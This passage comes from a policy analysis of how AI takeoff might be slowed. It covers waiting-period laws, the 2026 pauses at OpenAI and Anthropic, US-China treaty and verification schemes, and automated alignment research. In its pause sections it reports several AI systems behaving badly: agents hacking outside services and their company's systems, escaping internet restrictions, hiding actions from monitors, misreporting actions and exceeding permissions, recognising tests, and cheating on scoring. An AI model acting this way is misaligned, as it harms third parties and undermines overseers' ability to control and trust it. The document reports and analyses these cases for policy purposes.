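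A waiting period would probably favour the leading companies less than a licence would. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, smaller companies catching up could use their new models immediately while the leader had to wait, which would reduce the leader's advantage. The law could also exempt developers with little computing power from the most expensive audits.

Anthropic's own lobbying suggests that companies may instead try to weaken the rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called Amodei's essay "very good" in an X post reproduced by Common Dreams. But he objected that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which attempted none of the sensible things in the essay. Common Dreams describes an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic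 harm was imminent. Amodei now says he will make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing them into a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

### Could a government abuse the power to block?

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without saying how to control the officials who could shut it down. A government might block a company because its owners supported the opposition, or approve a dangerous model because the army wanted it. Amodei does propose a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but officials would still have to use their judgement. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is still weak. He would give the government the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh public safety against their own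 interests.

The risk that officials will misuse such a law depends on how much discretion it gives them. The AI Futures Project points out that officials could use individual risk assessments to punish a company they disliked, whereas a limit that applied equally to every company would be harder to misuse. A fixed waiting period would also be harder to misuse, though Amodei's version would let an agency extend it. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring any extension to apply to all frontier companies and letting them challenge it in court.

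Individual assessments can also be too lenient. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a future model will be. Companies might then continue taking serious risks with what Westover and Sheffield call "a stamp of approval".

### Is a speed limit too weak?

Many safety researchers think Amodei's proposal would do too little. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety organisation CivAI, said nothing in it would stop AI progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop.

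Häggström supposes it might take six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models to reach a dangerous level after self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add at most 12 weeks if each lasted 14 days, or up to 15 months if each lasted 75 days. In the 75-day case, the real delay would probably be shorter because older models would keep working during the waits.

Whether that is enough depends on what people need the time for. An extra three months could let a company finish testing a model, improve its security or warn the government about a problem, but would seldom be long enough to pass a new law. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, and he would begin with a pause while the United States tried to negotiate an agreement with China.

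A country acting alone can delay only as long as its lead lasts, unless it is willing to fall behind. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland's estimated delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within that lead, but a delay of several years would not. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because the models and algorithms they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

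### What could pass in the next Congress?

A law will become more likely in January 2027, when a Congress with a Democratic majority meets, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Any bill that has not passed before that Congress meets will expire and have to be reintroduced.

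Trump has described AI as a race the United States must win and has opposed what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" it. A permanent ban on superintelligence would therefore have little chance of becoming law while he is president, unless many Republicans supported it. Even some people who want strong AI laws have not endorsed a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

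Embedded evaluators have the broadest support among these proposals. Amodei, Ball and Lifland all favour them, Khanna's bill would require independent auditors inside every frontier company, and the voluntary White House accord signed in September recommends similar steps. A waiting period has less support, but the evaluators could collect the records needed to enforce one later. If Congress required only the evaluators, companies could still use each new model for research on the day they finished training it.

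## How far do voluntary pauses by companies slow progress?

Until a law makes AI companies wait, they decide for themselves when to slow down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back parts of their work, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. This delayed particular models, but no published measurement shows that AI progress as a whole slowed.

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward. Anthropic's delay in November affected pretraining, an earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.

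| Company, 2026 | Reason | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Some research, under tighter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | The attack, then a new model's hacking ability | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs |
| Anthropic, summer | Security and alignment work | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Lower-risk environments |
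| OpenAI, September | An agent got round internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Customer products |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions and exceeded its permissions | The model's public release | No new date | Work on the underlying model |
| Anthropic, November | Higher safety standards | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Safety and security work, with more staff |

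### OpenAI's summer pause

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems.

A second problem appeared on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

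OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September. If the largest run stopped on 20 July, it was paused for 39 days.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the restrictions changed the company's use of chips. The shutdown on 20 July sharply reduced the compute used for RL. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

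Researchers had found other work for the chips, which suggests that restricting one model will do little to slow a company that can run experiments on others. But that work may have been less valuable than the work on Astra, and the figures cover a single week at a company that chose what to publish. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's supply of compute had also grown.

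The new safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the models it watches. If that applied to all of a company's research, the same chips would do about 17% less useful work, whereas a two-week pause is about 4% of a year. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing this way.

### The September pause

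On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no live internet access found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

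The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause ended on 1 October, when RL training and internal use resumed. The incident happened 11 days earlier, but OpenAI decided on the wider halt only afterwards, so the wider halt may have lasted less than 11 days.

OpenAI used the pause to let teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and the company fixed the flaws before resuming.

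OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell that the pause was over. Outsiders also could not be sure that the repairs had worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

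OpenAI's commercial work continued. It released two models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week before 29 September, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). On 29 September it added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to that model's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2026). It also continued to expand its computing power, joining a data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio, according to *Pacing our model development*, its newsletter about its earlier pause.

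### A cancelled release

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks.

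OpenAI gave up a product, but cancelling a release does not necessarily slow the feedback loop. A company can still use an unreleased model for its own research or train it further. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it with more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6.

### Anthropic's pauses

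Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It did not publish figures on how this affected its research.

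The November delay was more unusual because no incident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work. That could slow capabilities research during the delay, though the staff may also find ways to improve the next model. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety.

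### Why the effect is hard to see

Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Such a delay could halve a three-month lead. OpenAI's 11-day halt was much shorter than the usual gap between companies, and even Anthropic's delay is short compared with the 6 to 12 months that Amodei thinks separate American and Chinese models.

Rivals kept releasing models. While OpenAI's largest run was on hold in August, xAI launched Grok 4.6. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These releases do not prove that the pauses changed any company's competitive position, since xAI and Anthropic had probably been working on the models for months.

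Capability indices are too coarse to detect such short delays. The best score in Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year on average, so a six-week halt by every company would leave it only 1.6 points lower than it would otherwise have been. The score also rises in jumps whenever someone releases a better model. If GPT-6 Astra had come out four weeks earlier, the average rise since GPT-5 would have been about 17 points a year instead of 16, and nobody could tell from one such difference whether a pause had slowed progress.

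The two companies that METR knows best don't offer a comparison between pausing and not pausing, because both held back some of their training in the summer of 2026. Both were also gaining from better AI tools, which makes the effect of the pauses harder to isolate. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace uses data up to late October, so any slowing from the summer pause was too small to cancel the acceleration. The estimate does not measure the effect of the later pretraining delay.

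The claim that companies sometimes pause voluntarily, delaying particular models, is graded "observed in AI". The claim that such pauses would slow a takeoff is graded "argued only".

### Why companies don't slow down for longer

Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and each scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The scores are invented and show only the order of each company's preferences.

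| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| A races | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

The two companies face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather slow down together (scoring 3 each) than race each other (2 each). But if B slows down, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race.

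OpenAI paused anyway, partly because carelessness can also hurt the company itself, which the table leaves out. If an agent escapes, the company can face lawsuits and investigations and lose customers. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A company therefore has good reason to pause long enough to fix a known fault. It has less reason to wait while governments prepare for a takeoff, because everyone would share the benefit but the company would bear most of the cost.

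The incentives would also change if the companies feared a disaster enough. If racing alone scored 2 instead of 4, each company would prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Both companies slowing down and both racing would then be stable outcomes, and reliable information about the rival could be enough to keep either from racing. In the original table, information alone would not help, because each company would still gain by racing. Changing that would take a penalty of more than one point.

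As AI automates more AI research, pausing alone would set a company back further, but a pause by all companies would be more useful to the public. Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI did all its research, the rival could make several months' worth of progress in that time, and the gap would keep growing. If research moved at ten times today's pace, a six-week pause by every company would hold back more than a year's worth of progress at today's rate.

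### Pause clauses in company rules

Companies' safety policies make allowances for this competition. Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Rodriguez paraphrases the clause more bluntly as permission to cut corners if someone else does.

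The clause could in theory discourage a rival from cutting corners, since OpenAI might do the same and remove the rival's advantage. But both companies would then have weaker safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions apply.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If every company adopted that rule, only the leader could ever have to pause. In a close race, no company would have to, even though that is when companies are most tempted to take risks.

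These policies can still matter, since the Preparedness Framework gave OpenAI a reason to restrict Astra before it had released the model or had any incident with it. But OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Rodriguez says outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of their tests as tests.

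### What could change the incentives?

In June Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. It wanted other leading companies to take part, and it wanted a credible way to show that each had slowed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, quotes the company as saying that "recursive self-improvement is not inevitable". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would never slow down.

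Amodei argued more strongly for a slowdown on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

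Musk's post does not show that he would slow down, because public support is easy to give and does not commit a company to a slower pace. Anthropic could carry out only the first of Amodei's three proposals on its own. Amodei has since asked Congress for a law, and Anthropic has introduced its 14-day wait for new models.

Embedded evaluators could do more than public statements, because they could see whether a company had paused training. They might have told the public when OpenAI resumed training in October. That would help companies that are willing to slow down if others do, though it could not stop a company that openly decides to race. It would also require that evaluators be free to publish what they find, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's report show how a company can limit that.

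The White House accord of 29 September adds little pressure. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA signed it with President Trump. WPXI describes it as voluntary and largely focused on measures such as internal and external audits. A company that broke it would face no legal penalty, so in the payoff table it would still gain by racing. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump said days before the signing that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

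Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree with each other to pause. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products might qualify. A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that the ban protected public safety. AI companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint slowdown, or Congress could write an exemption. Neither step is necessary when a company pauses alone.

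Investors could push companies to pause or to keep going. They might punish a company for falling behind, but they could also lose a great deal if its agents caused a disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August, and Axios noted that their different approaches to safety could put them on different release schedules. Some sceptics quoted by Stokel-Walker suspect that warnings about AI are partly a business strategy. If they are right, a company could gain from talking about a slowdown without carrying one out.

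In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to WPXI. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. But people who want a slowdown may still buy the best model available, which rewards the company that doesn't pause. Public opinion is more likely to change companies' incentives if it leads to a law that binds them all at once.

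## Could countries agree to slow down, and check that the others had?

A national law can bind every company in one country but not their rivals abroad. The American companies' closest rivals are Chinese, and Amodei estimates that they are 6 to 12 months behind. The four-month gap between open and closed models suggests a shorter lag, but that comparison leaves out models that American companies use only internally, so the lag may be longer than four months.

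The usual objection to one country slowing down alone is that it only changes who leads. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI oppose a ban on new American data centres, partly because companies could still build dangerous systems elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has tried to quantify the delay from a pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up.

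### Does a slower leader slow its followers?

The six-month estimate assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace after the Americans stopped. They might slow down, because the American models and methods they could copy would be less advanced, as the AI Futures Project points out. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

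Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind. The table shows how long they would take to catch up, depending on how much they slowed down.

| American companies | Chinese pace unchanged | Chinese pace falls to three-quarters | Chinese pace falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Slow to half speed | 12 months | 24 months | Never |

Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models, so the claim that one country's slowdown would slow the others is supported only by argument. The dependence could also shrink. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish their own methods, and a company whose AI did most of its research would have less need to copy American models.

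### A treaty, a shared ceiling or a threat

The MIRI treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to make it safe, which might take decades. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone can already download models that took more than the proposed limit to train, such as DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

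Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single unmonitored cluster of that size, running at its peak 8-bit speed, would need about a year to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits, so the treaty would also restrict algorithm research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size could weaken the limits with little warning.

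*AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends slowing AI development rather than halting it. Its "Plan A" delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China first declare their computing power and pause all new training. They then resume under what the plan calls total research transparency, in which the leading companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but keep the trained models themselves secure. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those systems to help make AI safe.

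*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal in which China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its new ones in Mongolia. Each country's new data centres would be within the other's reach, to discourage either from leaving the deal. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let its rival seize them.

The two plans differ over which danger is greater. The AI Futures Project expects that a complete halt would collapse within a decade or so and the race would then resume, perhaps in worse conditions. It would rather use the time to have carefully guarded AI systems do safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control such systems or rely on their research, so they prefer not to build them yet.

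In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described an arrangement that needs no treaty. A country that seemed about to gain a dominant lead in AI would expect rivals to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* lists the possible means as espionage, cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres or the infrastructure that supplies them.

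| | MIRI treaty | Plan A | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | AI capabilities, under a shared and rising ceiling | Any bid for dominance, with no agreed threshold |
| Who checks | A technical body and each country's intelligence services | Inspectors from the other country, helped by published research | Each country's intelligence services |
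| What follows a breach | Sanctions, then disruption of the project if needed | Destruction of the data centres | Cyberattacks or physical strikes |
| Evidence that it would slow a takeoff | Argued only | Argued only | Argued only |

Sabotage is a much less reliable threat than nuclear retaliation. A government can retaliate after it sees a missile launch, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the rival gained its advantage, while guessing what was happening inside a data centre. In a fast takeoff, the rival could gain years of progress while officials argued over intelligence reports. A mistaken attack could also start a war between nuclear powers, and even a successful one can backfire. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its weapons programme in secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend clear rules for escalation and more openness about data centres,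 which would make a mistake less likely but would require some of the cooperation that the threat was meant to replace.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Inspectors would need to know where a country's AI chips are and what those chips are computing. They could already locate many of the chips by tracing sales records from the few manufacturers. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would still matter, because it amounts to 15,000 of every million chips, about seven times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

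*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation but have no equivalent way to detect a smuggled chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break such an agreement.

Once inspectors have found a site, they can visit it and count the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls these visits an established but invasive method. It also describes a newer method that needs no visit, in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which would rule out Beijing for a server in Frankfurt. But each chip would prove its identity with a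 secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from somewhere else.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A power meter shows how hard they are working but not what they are computing. Chips could report their own activity, but an owner could refuse to install the necessary software, and Scher and colleagues consider the technology immature. They would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster in a way that both sides could trust. The device is still a schematic design, and it could not reveal an undeclared cluster.

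Inspectors could also question people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so interviews and whistleblower programmes could cover many of them. Such programmes would work worst in a country that could punish an employee's family for talking.

| Method | What it can show | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Where most chips went | Now, though smuggling leaves gaps |
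| Site visits | Which chips are in a building | Now, with the host's consent |
| Power monitoring | How hard a site is working | Now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether people are doing forbidden research | As soon as governments agree on access |
| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Untested as part of a treaty |
| On-chip reports or separate monitors | What kind of work the chips are doing | In one to two years, by the AI Futures Project's estimate |

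The estimate of one to two years may be optimistic, because it comes from supporters of a plan that depends on the technology. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends building test hardware and a single fully verifiable data centre first. Refitting the world's data centres would be a much larger job.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors already use site visits, records and interviews, so these methods are graded "observed in other technologies". The claim that rival governments could reliably monitor each other's AI work is graded "argued only".

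### Why automated research is harder to detect than a training run

Training a leading model keeps tens of thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Automated research can use the same chips in ways that are much harder to recognize. Copies of a finished model read results, write code and choose experiments, which from outside looks much like answering customers' questions. The experiments can be small and spread across many sites.

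A 25-megawatt site with 10,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs could, at peak speed, perform 10²² operations in about a minute. It could therefore complete around 1,500 training runs of that size a day, all below the treaty's threshold for approval. To police these runs, inspectors would have to rely on the separate restrictions on research.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests enforcing those restrictions by having owners of monitored clusters submit their training code, so that inspectors can look for new methods. A country with a small secret data centre would still want to use the monitored clusters, because they hold most of the computing power, so inspectors would have a chance to catch it. But if AI agents wrote hundreds of experiments a day, people could not read all the code and would need AI to check it. Each side would then have to trust that AI.

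Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their treaty, which mainly controls training. They warn that once AI can do much of AI development, governments would also need more invasive controls on running existing models. They wrote in November 2025, before the steep rise in Anthropic's automation index, so a treaty signed now might need those controls from the start.

The opening pause in Plan A would be simpler to check. Companies could run approved models but not train anything, so inspectors would only have to tell running from training. Automated researchers could still propose better training methods, but they could not test them on the monitored chips. They could also keep improving the tools that existing models use.

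### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents.

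EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Two days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

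Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

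None of these measures limits how fast either country may develop AI. The incident channel is graded "observed in other technologies" as a way to manage a crisis, because Cold War hotlines served that purpose, but a warning sent after an accident does not slow research. Trump has repeatedly refused to slow down, and at the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. But the Council is unlikely to impose a slowdown on the leading developers, because the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

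### Would the rivals ever stop?

In panel remarks quoted by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. This is the strongest version of the argument that rivals will keep going because each still hopes to win. Chinese officials could quote Trump to make the same argument about the United States.

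The AI Futures Project thinks China might agree to a deal because it is behind, and freezing the race would turn a likely defeat into a tie. By the same logic, the United States has less reason to sign, and its leading companies have even less because they would lose their advantage. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours a longer American lead, partly to gain leverage over China. A longer lead might make China more willing to accept limits, but it could also persuade American leaders that they do not need a deal.

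Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. He reports that the plan's authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. These figures imply only about a 2–8% chance that the plan happens and lasts a decade without being seriously weakened. The AI Futures Project replies that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. That is a reasonable defence of the plan's aims, but governments still need a policy for the more likely case in which no such agreement exists.

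Critics also fear that an agreement would reward whichever side cheated. A cheat's gain would depend on how many chips it could hide. If λ is 1 in the growth equation, a research loop on 1.5% of a country's chips would start at 1.5% of the speed it would have on all of them. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, an estimate that counts as "modelled".

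That margin could shrink if the secret project stole a powerful trained model or obtained better algorithms. Plan A keeps the models locked up but publishes the algorithms, so every public breakthrough would also help the secret project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses a point in the scenario where researchers find a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators find it alarming. Even with perfect inspections, the two governments would have to agree on what to forbid, and by then the secret project would already have the method.

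## Which choices would change what a fast takeoff does without slowing it?

The harm from a fast takeoff depends partly on how quickly people can respond. Suppose AI progress creates one serious new threat a year, such as a new way of breaking into computers, and a defence takes a year to build. If progress speeds up tenfold and defences still take a year, ten new threats appear in the time it takes to build one defence. Halving that time would cut the number to five, as would halving the pace of AI progress.

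MacAskill and Moorhouse call this mismatch "asymmetric acceleration". They compare it to living through a century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If the past century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that institutions may not speed up along with AI. But the shock of faster progress could also push governments into reforms. Even if nothing slows the takeoff, policy can make institutions respond faster or start responding earlier.

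### Automated safety research

AI that speeds up AI research could also speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic on ten known failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and inventing facts.

For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each trial trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

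Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test withheld from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, but none of the reported methods came from cheating.

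In a takeoff, each AI system might have to align a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early Opus was only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5. It scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Sonnet 5 scored 156, a difference the best public models gain in about seven weeks at their recent pace. Sonnet 5 had also worked to improve its score on the same kind of simulated conversations used for the final test.

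The study does not show that AI could align a far stronger system, because for every failure in it, the agents could test whether a fix had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that no such test exists for the most important question, whether a very powerful AI would cause a catastrophe if it could, because nobody can safely give it the chance. Researchers have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model.

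That judgement can be wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three would miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect more shared blind spots when copies of one model do the research. They also expect that training AI to win human approval will leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. In most sciences, a later experiment exposes the error, but here a company might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

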